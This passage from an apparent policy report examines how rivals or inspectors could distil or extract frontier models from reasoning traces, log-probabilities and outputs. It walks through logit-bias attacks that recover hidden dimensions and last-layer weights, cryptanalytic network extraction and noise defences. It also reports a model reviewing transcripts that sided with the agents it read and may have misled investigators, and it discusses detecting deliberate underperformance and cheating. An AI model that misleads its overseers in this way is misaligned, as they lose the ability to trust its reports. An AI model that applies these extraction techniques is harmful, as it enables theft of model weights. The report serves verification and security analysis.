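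The rebuilt traces keep more of the real traces' value in some results than in others. With R1 as the teacher and the weak open model as the source of examples, the rebuilt traces raised the Qwen student from 28.3% to 36.3% on JEEBench and the Llama student from 42.1% to 50.2% on MATH500. Each gain was about half of the gain from the real traces. On JEEBench, the Llama student did as well with the rebuilt traces as with the real ones. The weak model's own traces had made both students worse on JEEBench, so the improvement came from R1's answers and summaries.

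The results for GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model that actually hides its traces, are less impressive than they first appear. The table again shows the percentage of correct answers, for the two tests on which the students usually improved.

| Student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
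| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| The weak open model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Traces rebuilt with the weak open model | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| Traces rebuilt with R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |

The Llama student scored 42.1% on MATH500 before any training and 52.4% after it, a gain of about 10 points. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the 36-point gap between 52.4% and the 16.4% it scored when trained on answers and summaries, but most of that gap exists because training on GPT-5.4 mini's raw output made the student worse. The Qwen student's 1.6% on JEEBench suggests that it had learned to write summaries instead of solutions, since it is unlikely to have lost its knowledge of physics.

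The more important comparison is with R1's own traces, which a rival could have used without querying GPT-5.4 mini. The traces rebuilt with R1 were better in one column of the table, equal in one and worse in two. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, scoring 87.1% on JEEBench against 85.1%, so the students had little to gain from GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to help most when the hidden model is much stronger than anything the rival has. GPT-5.4 mini was much stronger than the weak open model, and the traces rebuilt with that model lifted Qwen by 2 and 3 points over the untrained student. These gains could be due to chance, because the margin of error on a test of 500 questions is about 4 points.

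When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of questions to GPT-5.4 mini from 5,000 to 15,000, with R1 as the source of examples, the Qwen student's MATH500 score rose from 67.0% to 80.8% and its JEEBench score from 38.8% to 44.5%. With 5,000 questions, the student still scored lower on MATH500 than it had before training. The average evaluation has only 2,400 rollouts, but a rival could easily make up the difference by also buying ordinary access, since 10,000 queries cost only $173.

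Hidden traces may also leak directly. In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported that they could recover them from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They disclosed the weakness responsibly and proposed fixes, but an owner that plans to give a rival's engineers an interface that hides the traces should allow for the chance that the engineers could recover them.

### What full traces add to summaries

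The R1 experiment gives the clearest estimate of what a rival gains from full traces instead of summaries, because it is the only case where the real traces were available for comparison. If B trains directly on what it receives, full traces beat summaries by an average of 9 points across the two students and three tests. If B first rebuilds traces from the summaries, even using a weak model, the average advantage falls to about 3 points. That advantage is 9 points for Llama in mathematics, 7 for Qwen on JEEBench, and 2 or less in the other four comparisons.

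These students had 7 and 8 billion weights and were learning to solve exam questions. If B already has a strong reasoning model, the traces and answers worth having are those for problems that A's model can solve and B's can't. On such problems, B's rebuilding model would have to invent reasoning that leads to an answer it could not have found itself, and that reasoning would probably often be bad. Hiding traces is therefore likely to protect A best where its lead is greatest.

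### Letting an evaluator read without letting a rival copy

A could give B the traces for only a sample of the rollouts. If B reads the traces of 100 rollouts, drawn at random from 2,400, and finds no sign that the model held back, B can be 95% confident that such signs would appear in fewer than about 3% of all 2,400. One hundred traces is less than half the 237 examples that Wu and colleagues used to improve their student by 14 points. B has to draw the sample after the rollouts have finished, because otherwise A would know which ones it had to show and could take special care over them.

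Which rollouts B sees could also depend on what the check is for. Deliberate underperformance shows up in failed attempts, and their traces usually teach a student less than those of successful ones, though a model that fails on purpose may write down the method it decides not to use. Cheating shows up in successes, whose traces A would most like to keep secret. But A has a reason to reveal the ones in which the model cheated, because discounting those successes lowers the model's score. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how large this effect can be. An agreement could give B the right to a sample of failures and leave A to produce the trace of any success it wants discounted.

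A second possibility is for B's experts to read all the traces on A's premises and take none away. The Hugging Face investigation is a useful precedent. Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages of raw trace in their private report to OpenAI. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version and had them paraphrase the rest. Thirty short passages are too few to train a model on. Readers can still remember ideas, such as a way of organising a long task, but not the thousands of examples that fine-tuning needs.

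Reading traces takes time, however. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 160,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the 3 to 50 million tokens that a model probably writes in one evaluation would take 19 to 310 days. Twenty readers could finish the smaller amount in a day and the larger in about three weeks. The Hugging Face transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens each, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. It missed data, made up differences between datasets and tended to side with the agents whose transcripts it was reading. The model had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

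Rival states would find this arrangement harder to accept. B would be unlikely to trust A's model to review evidence against A, and if B brought its own best model to A's premises, it would risk A stealing the weights. B would also have to trust the transcripts. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts it handed over, and the investigators saw no sign of removal, but a rival state's inspection would be meant to check such claims by the owner.

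Finally, A and B could let a third party read the traces and report to B. For the pilot assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have left the pilot without METR disclosing it. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. Its agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI more control. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, and METR notes that the company could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, although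 METR changed none.

B would get little from a reader whom A can silence. The two could avoid this by agreeing beforehand on a short list of questions that the reader must answer, whatever the answers are. OpenAI and the Hugging Face investigators fixed seven questions in advance, though OpenAI kept the right to redact non-public information from the replies. A fixed list also limits how much the reader can reveal by accident.

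A third party that stores traces becomes a target. METR (2026) has described two attacks on its systems. In March, someone stole a key to publicly available models and used up about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched its systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR had mistakenly left some sensitive model data reachable through a public tool. METR puts hidden traces in the same sensitivity category as that data. It believes the attackers never reached the data, and it has since tightened its security. But the attackers seemed to be after money, and a state's intelligence service would probably have tried harder. The third party could avoid storing traces by reading them on A's premises and sending B only the answers to the agreed questions.

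## Recovering parameters from logits and log-probabilities

An evaluator who can't read a model's reasoning may ask for its log-probabilities instead, because they show how close the model came to a dangerous answer it never wrote. A rival could use the same numbers as soft labels to train a student model, or to calculate some of the original model's weights. In 2024, researchers calculated some of the weights of two commercial models this way for less than $20.

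Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) described the method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* as the first to extract precise, nontrivial information from a commercial language model that outsiders can only query. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind or at universities, and one worked at OpenAI, which had agreed to let them attack its models. Earlier researchers had copied entire neural networks almost exactly, but only small ones whose inputs they could vary by tiny amounts. Those methods fail on language models, which accept only whole tokens. Carlini and colleagues instead started with the model's last layer.

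### Counting the hidden dimension

The logits are *z* = *W h*, where *h* holds *d* numbers and *W* has *d* columns. Every logit vector is therefore a sum of *W*'s columns weighted by the entries of *h*, so logit vectors can vary in only *d* independent ways, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Once B has collected *d* linearly independent logit vectors, it can write any other logit vector as a weighted sum of them.

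In this example, a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and *d* = 2. B sends it three prompts and sees only the last three columns of this table.

| Token | Row of *W* | Logits for prompt 1, where *h* = (1, 2) | Logits for prompt 2, where *h* = (3, 1) | Logits for prompt 3, where *h* = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
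| Fourth | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −1 |

The logits for prompt 3 are exactly 0.6 times those for prompt 1 minus 0.2 times those for prompt 2. For the fourth token, for example, 0.6 × 0 − 0.2 × 5 = −1. The logits for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two, so B concludes that *d* is 2.

With thousands of prompts, B needs a systematic way to count the independent directions. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard calculation that splits any table of numbers *Q* into three:

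*Q* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

The columns of *U* are perpendicular directions. Σ holds each direction's singular value, which measures how far the data extend that way. *V* records how much of each direction every prompt uses. The toy table's singular values are 7.60, 3.21 and 0. Two are nonzero, so *d* = 2.

Computers round their numbers, so in a real model the surplus singular values come out tiny instead of zero. B looks for the point where the singular values suddenly drop. Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. The number of sizeable singular values rose with each new prompt and stopped at 2,048. On five of the six open models they tested, their estimate was within one of the true dimension. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768 because the model only uses 757 directions at its normal numerical precision. Storing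 a model's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 made no meaningful difference to the results.

The method also works on log-probabilities if B first subtracts each vector's average, which removes the constant separating the log-probabilities from the logits.

### From the hidden dimension to the weights

The SVD also recovers the last layer, *W*, up to multiplication by an invertible *d* by *d* matrix *G* that B doesn't know. If B keeps the *d* columns of *U* with sizeable singular values and multiplies each by its singular value, the result is *W G*.

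The toy case shows where *G* comes from. Put the logits for prompts 1 and 2 side by side:

| Token | B's table | True *W* |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Second | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Third | (3, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Fourth | (0, 5) | (2, −1) |

B's table is *W* multiplied by a matrix *G* whose columns are the two hidden vectors, (1, 2) and (3, 1), which B never saw. The SVD gives a different *G* but leaves B equally uncertain. In B's version, the third prompt's hidden vector is (0.6, −0.2) instead of (0, 1), but the logits are the same. B cannot determine from the outputs which version is inside A's model. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for all common language model designs, nobody can recover *W* exactly from the outputs alone.

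For a model with 100,000 tokens and a *d* of 10,000, *W* has a billion numbers and *G* has 100 million, so the outputs determine about 90% of the layer. B can do slightly better, because modern models rescale *h* to a fixed length before the last step. The hidden vectors then lie on a sphere, and the logits lie on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) whose shape B can fit. This cuts the remaining unknown numbers by about half. The rest is a rotation, and Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains why it stays hidden. If A rotated *W* and every *h* to match, the two changes would cancel and every logit would stay the same.

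Carlini and colleagues ran the ellipsoid step only on a model with 14 million weights and considered it prohibitive for large ones. At *d* = 10,000, B would need about 50 million logit vectors and, in the worst case, roughly 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A state could perhaps manage that, but all that querying and computation would recover only another 5% of one layer.

### Obtaining full logits from an interface that shows five

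No company sold access to a model's full logits. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number that the software adds to a chosen token's logit before computing the probabilities. Customers use this to ban a word or force an answer into a fixed format.

The attack uses the bias to push hidden tokens into view. Suppose the interface shows only the top two of three tokens, whose logits are 5, 3 and 1. B sees the first two tokens but not the third. It then asks again with a bias of 10 on the third token, which raises that logit to 11. The interface now shows the third token, with a log-probability of −0.003, and the first, with −6.003. If *y* stands for the log-probabilities, *b* for the bias and *R* for a reference token that stays visible throughout, then

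*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *b*

In the example this gives 6 − 10 = −4, the true gap between 1 and 5. With five visible tokens, one of them the reference, each query reveals four new logits, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. To find only *d*, B can stop after covering slightly more than *d* tokens.

Even if a tighter interface shows B only the top token's log-probability and only lets B lower another token's logit by 1, B can still work out that token's probability. In the same example, lowering the second token's logit by 1 raises the first token's probability from 86.7% to 93.6%, from which B can calculate that the second token had a probability of 11.7%.

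B can recover logits without log-probabilities if it can still set the bias. It raises the bias on a token until the model starts to output that token, and that bias equals the gap between the token's logit and that of the token the model output before. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the method that uses a reference token. No attacker could do very much better, since each reply is one token out of 100,000 and so contains at most about 17 bits of information.

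### What the attack cost

Carlini and colleagues attacked five of OpenAI's models. OpenAI confirmed that every hidden dimension they found was correct.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
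| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports recovering the output projection matrix *W* only for Ada and Babbage, with an average error below 0.0007 after aligning the result with the real weights. For the other three models, the researchers recovered only the hidden dimension, to keep the weights secure. The abstract's $2,000 estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo applies to the cheaper of the two versions tested. Recovering *W* for either version would have taken up to 400 million queries, so a provider monitoring its traffic might well have noticed.

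They also named Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable, and Google changed its interface in response. They published no figures for PaLM-2 because OpenAI's were the only commercial models they had permission to attack.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness, which they describe in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 complete probability lists from GPT-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The interface sometimes gave different numbers for the same query, perhaps because several slightly different copies of the model were answering. They used the gap between the top two tokens to identify which copy had replied.

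The singular values of GPT-3.5-turbo's outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Developers usually choose powers of two, so Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096 and that about 500 corrupted replies had added spurious directions. They put the cost at under $1,000. Nobody has publicly confirmed the guess, and it assumes that OpenAI chose a power of two, which it had not done for Babbage-002, whose hidden dimension is 1,536.

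### What customers can still see

According to the post accompanying *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues had the idea for the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial interfaces. They warned the companies that December. Google changed its interface after the customary 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024 by preventing the logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities customers see. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

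OpenAI's change made the attack more expensive but still possible. In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* described a way around the change. An attacker can record the top token's log-probability, then search for the smallest bias that makes the model choose a different token. That bias equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities.

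The search takes several queries per token, but B doesn't have to repeat it for the entire vocabulary for every prompt. Finlayson and colleagues showed that once B has complete lists for *d* prompts, it can calculate the full list for any new prompt from the values of just *d* tokens. For a model like GPT-3.5-turbo on the original interface, they estimated that this would reduce the queries needed for each further list from 20,000 to about 800.

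Since then the companies have offered less and less. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), OpenAI was by October 2025 the only major commercial provider that gave any access to log-probabilities, and then only for a handful of models and through workarounds. The best evidence for 2026 comes from customers on OpenAI's developer forum. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one quotes the error message that customers can expect from the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In January, the developer who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* could still get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by switching their reasoning off. Another developer reports in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* that GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that doesn't reason, returned the top 20 log-probabilities. OpenAI's reasoning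 models do not accept a logit bias.

In early 2026, therefore, an ordinary customer could still get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by turning off reasoning, but apparently could not set the logit bias that the attack needs to reveal hidden tokens. The posts don't cover models released later in the year.

### What an inspecting state would see

An inspecting state would ask for more access than customers get, and if A gave it full logits, it would not need any tricks. The model produces a logit vector for every token it writes, so the earlier example of a 50-call rollout, in which the model wrote 10,000 tokens, would give B 10,000 vectors. If *d* is 10,000, B would have enough data to find it early in the second rollout. B might need a few more rollouts, because consecutive tokens in one text may give less varied vectors than the random prompts that Carlini and colleagues used.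 In either case, a cap on rollouts would limit what B can distil but would not protect the last layer.

A could give B log-probabilities for only a fixed list of tokens. The attack needs more than *d* tokens per prompt, so if the list had 1,000 tokens, B would learn only that *d* is at least 1,000. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar cap for commercial interfaces but point out that an attacker could get around it with many accounts. An inspection has a single known client, so this workaround would not be available. B would have to choose the list beforehand and keep it, because with a new list each day it could resend the same prompts and collect log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A thousand tokens should be enough to test whether the model was about to start a forbidden answer, as long as B knows how such answers begin.

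A could also protect *W* by showing only the top 20 tokens and refusing any logit bias, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an interface without a bias. But this does little against distillation, because most of the training value remains. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) calculates how much such an interface hides. If it shows true log-probabilities, any two complete lists that fit them can differ by at most the share of probability that is out of view. In the three-token example, the top two tokens have 98.4% of the probability, so the uncertainty is 1.6%. The small Qwen students described earlier needed only the top 15 tokens from a teacher of their own family. The restriction does hide from B the rare dangerous token that ranks 21st or lower.

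Log-probabilities can also leak text that A wants to keep private. *Better Language Model Inversion* describes how attackers can use them to reconstruct a hidden prompt. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used the top 20 logits, with as few as 100 examples, to predict better than chance properties of the input that the model hadn't been asked about. Such leaks could expose A's standing instructions to its model, but they wouldn't give B any weights.

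### Hiding the layer behind noise

If A does want to show full logits, it can add random noise to them, but simple noise is easy to defeat. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds. If the noise is fresh each time, B can send the same prompt repeatedly and average the replies, and in the paper's tests about 40 repeats were enough to weaken the protection. If the noise is the same for every prompt, it shifts all the vectors equally and leaves the number of directions almost unchanged. The paper also tested sorting the noise to keep the tokens in their original order, which would preserve the model's preferences. On Mistral-7B, an open French model, the hidden dimension could be recovered from the sorted noise alone, because the order of the tokens depends on *W*.

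Their own method calculates the noise from *h* with a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't average it out by repeating the prompt. The noise for different prompts looks unrelated. Before adding the noise, the method reshapes the logits so that the tokens' order is less likely to change. The method withstood every attack they tried, and the quality of the model's text stayed high.

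Noise in the logits is a bigger problem for an evaluator than for a customer who only reads the text. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 on a logit will typically change a small probability by a factor of up to about 2.7. B could accept this if it only needs to know whether the probability of a dangerous answer is one in a hundred or one in a million, but not if the agreement sets a precise threshold.

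It also takes less noise to hide the weights than to hide *d*. Khilar added increasing amounts of independent noise to the logits of a toy model with a hidden dimension of 64. The error in the recovered *W* grew in proportion to the noise, but *d* was still readable when the noise was as large as the logits themselves. Carlini and colleagues suggest disguising *d* directly. They attached extra columns of small weights to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and fed them random numbers, making its 768 dimensions look like 1,024.

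The newest attack is a reason not to offer a logit bias at all. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (October 2026) recovered the last layer of a tiny model using only the tokens it returned under different biases. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that tokens alone can be enough, but they assumed that an attacker could learn only the gaps between logits, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The newer attack recovered the complete logits, with errors of a few millionths, because a computer rounds the result when it adds a bias to a logit, and the rounding depends on the logit's actual value. The model had about 260,000 weights and a hidden dimension of 64, so it is not yet known whether the attack works on a model of commercial size.

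### A signature that helps the inspector

B can also use the same mathematics legitimately, to check that A hasn't swapped the model. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the set of logit vectors a model can produce identifies it almost uniquely. They took an output from one stage in the training of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and found that it matched the set for that stage but not the sets for the stages just before and after.

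B could therefore record this signature at the first inspection and check it at each later one. If the logits and the signature are both unchanged, A is still running the same model. If the logits change but the signature doesn't, A may have altered the model's standing instructions or retrained only the earlier layers. Full fine-tuning changes the signature. The test can't show that the inspected model is the one A uses elsewhere unless B can also get logits from there.

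A signature made of logits reveals the model's last layer as well as its identity, but B may be able to identify the model from token rankings alone. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) examined interfaces that return only the order of the most likely tokens. The order of the top *k* tokens was enough to identify Pythia-70M once *k* exceeded about 370, while *W* stayed hidden until *k* reached about 16,000. Even complete rankings gave only a coarse copy of *W*, and the researchers estimate that an accurate one could take exponentially many samples. An agreement could use rankings to let B confirm the model's identity without revealing the last layer, but nobody has tested this on a model of the size a government would inspect.

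### The value of one layer to a rival

If a model has a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a *d* of 10,000, its last layer has a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total. B would have the step that turns *h* into logits, but not the rest of the model, which turns text into *h*. B couldn't usefully attach the layer to its own model either, because that model arranges the numbers in *h* differently. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer and no obvious way to extend the method to the layer beneath. Finlayson and colleagues likewise thought that knowing the hidden dimension would not help a competitor improve its own model.

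The hidden dimension gives B a rough clue to the size of A's model. In Meta's first LLaMA family, the version with 7 billion weights has a hidden dimension of 4,096, and the version with 65 billion, about nine times as many, has a hidden dimension of 8,192. Finlayson and colleagues used this kind of comparison to suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active weights. They warned that the total could be much higher if OpenAI had used a mixture of experts, a design in which the model uses only part of its weights for each token. B could make a similar estimate from how fast the model runs and what A charges for it. From such an estimate, B could learn something about A's costs, and perhaps about the chips A needs to serve the model, but not how to train one.

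Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than distillation does. The evidence so far suggests that they don't. In the LIMO experiment, 817 worked solutions raised a student's score on a hard mathematics examination by 40 points, whereas nobody has published any gain from having another model's last layer. The value of log-probabilities as soft labels would give A a better reason to withhold them, though the written answers already give B much of what it needs for distillation.

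## How much of a model can be rebuilt without its weights

The attack on logits recovers only about 0.1% of the weights in a trillion-weight model. How much of the rest B could rebuild depends on what it would accept as a copy and how much access A gives it to the model's internals.

### What counts as a copy

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes two measures of a behavioural copy. Accuracy is the share of test questions that the copy answers correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. If A's model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and B's copy answers 85 correctly but matches A's model on only 75, the copy is more capable than the original but a rather poor imitation of it.

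An exact copy has to match the original on every possible input. Researchers call this functional equivalence, and it doesn't require identical weights. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. In a ReLU network, the kind that most of this research attacks, that function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Doubling a ReLU neuron's weights and constant also leaves the output unchanged if the weights that the next layer applies to that neuron are halved. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes parameter extraction as recovering weights that may differ from the originals only in ways that don't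 change the network's function.

B doesn't need a faithful or exact copy of A's model to check A's claim. To gain abilities, B needs a model that is accurate on the tasks it cares about, and a state with a good base model can get one by distillation. A faithful copy would mainly help B attack A's public systems, because an input that fools the copy is likely to fool the original too. An exact copy would also give B abilities its queries never covered, and would be most useful to a state with no strong model to start from.

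### Exact extraction of small networks

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues attacked prediction services that returned a precise confidence value with each answer (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, *Navigating the Deep*, 2025). One target was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability *p*. Since log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) equals the weighted sum, each query gives one linear equation in the weights. For a model with 1,000 weights and a constant, 1,001 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for the whole model.

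A network with several layers doesn't reduce to one set of linear equations. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov approached the problem as codebreakers, since a network, like a cipher, passes its input through many rounds of simple arithmetic that depend on secret numbers. Their attack uses the point at which a ReLU neuron switches on. Take a network with one hidden neuron:

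*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 3 × max(0, 2*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 6)

B starts at (0, 0) and increases *x*₁. The output stays at 0 until *x*₁ = 3, then rises by 6 per unit. When B moves through the same point in the *x*₂ direction, the slope changes by 12, so the weight on *x*₂ is twice the weight on *x*₁. The neuron's sum must be zero at (3, 0), which fixes the constant. B writes down 6 × max(0, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 3), which equals *f* everywhere but has different weights.

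In a larger network, B also has to work out on which side of the bend the neuron is active. This is hard because max(0, *u*) = *u* + max(0, −*u*), and other neurons could supply the extra *u*. Once B has settled this for every neuron in the layer, it can calculate the layer's output for any input and attack the next layer in the same way.

Carlini and his co-authors extracted a digit-recognition network with 100,000 weights in about 3 million queries and less than an hour. But their search for the weights' signs took time that grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and they could handle networks of only about three layers. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a much faster way to get the signs and reported extracting a network with 1.2 million weights, but they assumed that the attacker already knew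 the size of every weight. When other researchers ran the whole procedure, they could not recover the weights beyond the third layer.

Liu and colleagues were the first to run an attack from start to finish in polynomial time, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network. They extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. For one trained to classify photographs, they recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but the copy was reliable on only 73% of inputs. The 99.9% figure overstates the attack's success because about 98% of this network's weights are in its first layer, which is the easiest to attack. On a network with 16 neurons per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer.

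Two papers from September 2026 removed other assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing the number of layers or their widths. It guesses the width of a layer and partly recovers the next one. If the guess is too high, the recovered weights end in a row of zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the label the network outputs, such as "7" for a picture of a digit. It searches for inputs where the label changes. These lie on the boundary between two classes, which is made of flat pieces and bends wherever a neuron switches on or off.

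The table rounds the query counts. Where the papers give only the layer sizes, the number of weights is calculated from them.

| Attack | What the attacker saw | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | Raw output | Up to 3 | 100,000 | 3 million | Complete |
| *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | Raw output | 8 of 256 neurons | 1.2 million | – | Signs only |
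| Liu and colleagues | Raw output | 8 of 8 neurons | 25,000 | 930 million | Reliable on 73% of inputs |
| Shen and colleagues | Raw output, design unknown | 2 of 64 neurons | 55,000 | 8 to 14 million | Complete |
| Ito and colleagues | Label only | 4 of 16 neurons | 14,000 | 5 billion | Same label on 98 to 100% of random inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | Label only | 6 of 16 neurons | 14,000 | 106 billion | Same label on over 99% of random inputs |

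None of the later complete attacks in the table copied a network as large as the one from 2020, but researchers have since copied deeper networks and reduced what the attacker has to know. The attack by Ito and colleagues comes closest to black-box inspection, where B sees only chosen tokens, but it also needed by far the most queries. Two extra layers added about 500 weights and multiplied the queries by 20. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise, not pictures of digits, so their figures don't show how often the copy would read a real digit the same way as the original.

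### Why nobody has done this to a large language model

The 2020 attack took 30 queries per weight. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would take 30 trillion queries. This is an underestimate, because deeper models have needed more queries per weight. The number of queries is also only part of the difficulty.

The attack has to change an input by tiny amounts, which B can't do to a model that accepts only whole tokens. It also needs very precise outputs. All the complete attacks in the table assume that the network calculates in high precision, typically 64 bits per number. Companies usually run language models with 16 bits or fewer, which keeps about three significant digits, and the rounding error can be larger than the difference B is trying to measure. Abad and colleagues tried to reduce the error by using all of a network's outputs instead of one. This helped most at 32 bits,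 but some of their refinements could make the estimates worse at lower precision.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) also sets these attacks aside because they rely on high precision and on small or simple networks. It instead examines inferring the weights by measuring a processor's power use, which its subtitle calls "harder than you think". Inspectors working beside A's machines would have a chance to take such measurements, unlike remote customers.

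Large language models also differ in design, since nearly all of them are transformers. A transformer alternates attention, which lets each token's vector draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, with feed-forward blocks, which process each vector separately. These blocks usually use smooth functions instead of the ReLU, so there is no sharp bend to look for. Researchers have begun to move beyond plain ReLU networks in two 2026 papers, though neither targets a complete language model. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* deals with convolutional networks, which process images, and *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* deals with the feed-forward blocks inside a transformer.

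### Counting the bits

Better methods might overcome some of these obstacles, but B can't recover more information than it receives. The following count is this report's own arithmetic.

A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each hold 8 × 10¹² bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. The average evaluation on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard used 280 million tokens per model, of which the model probably wrote only 3 to 50 million. Those tokens would carry at most about 0.01% as many bits as the weights hold. Even if the model had written all 280 million, they would carry under 5 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.06%. Most tokens are also easy to predict from the ones before them, so they carry much less than 17 bits.

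To reach 8 × 10¹² bits from text alone, B would need at least 470 billion tokens, about 1,700 times as many as the evaluation used. Even the collection that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies, which Lambert estimated at 150 to 400 billion tokens, is too small. Storing the weights at 4 bits each would halve the requirement, but a single evaluation would still fall far short.

The limit rules out rebuilding an unknown model from nothing, but it doesn't apply to distillation, where B's student already has weights of its own. That is why fewer than a thousand examples could improve the LIMO student so much.

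Full logits contain far more information. If *d* is 10,000, each logit vector comes from 10,000 independent numbers, or up to 160,000 bits per token at 16 bits each. Over 280 million tokens, that is more than 4 × 10¹³ bits, five times what the weights hold. This is also an overestimate, because much of the text an agent reads is repeated, and repeated text gives the same vectors. The 3 to 50 million tokens the model wrote would give between 6% and 100% of the bits needed. But a model calculates logits at every position it reads, so B could make up any shortfall by sending its own text and requesting the logits.

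One evaluation's text therefore contains too little information to recover all the weights, but its logits may contain enough. To do so from logits, B would have to solve for a trillion unknown numbers whose effects pass through perhaps a hundred layers before B can see them, and nobody has published a practical way of doing this. B could instead train a model of the same design to produce the same logits, but this is distillation, which gives a behavioural copy with different weights.

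### Seeing inside: activations

Activations remove much of the computational difficulty because they let B treat each layer separately. Suppose that one step in A's model multiplies a vector *x* by a table of weights *M*:

*y* = *M x*

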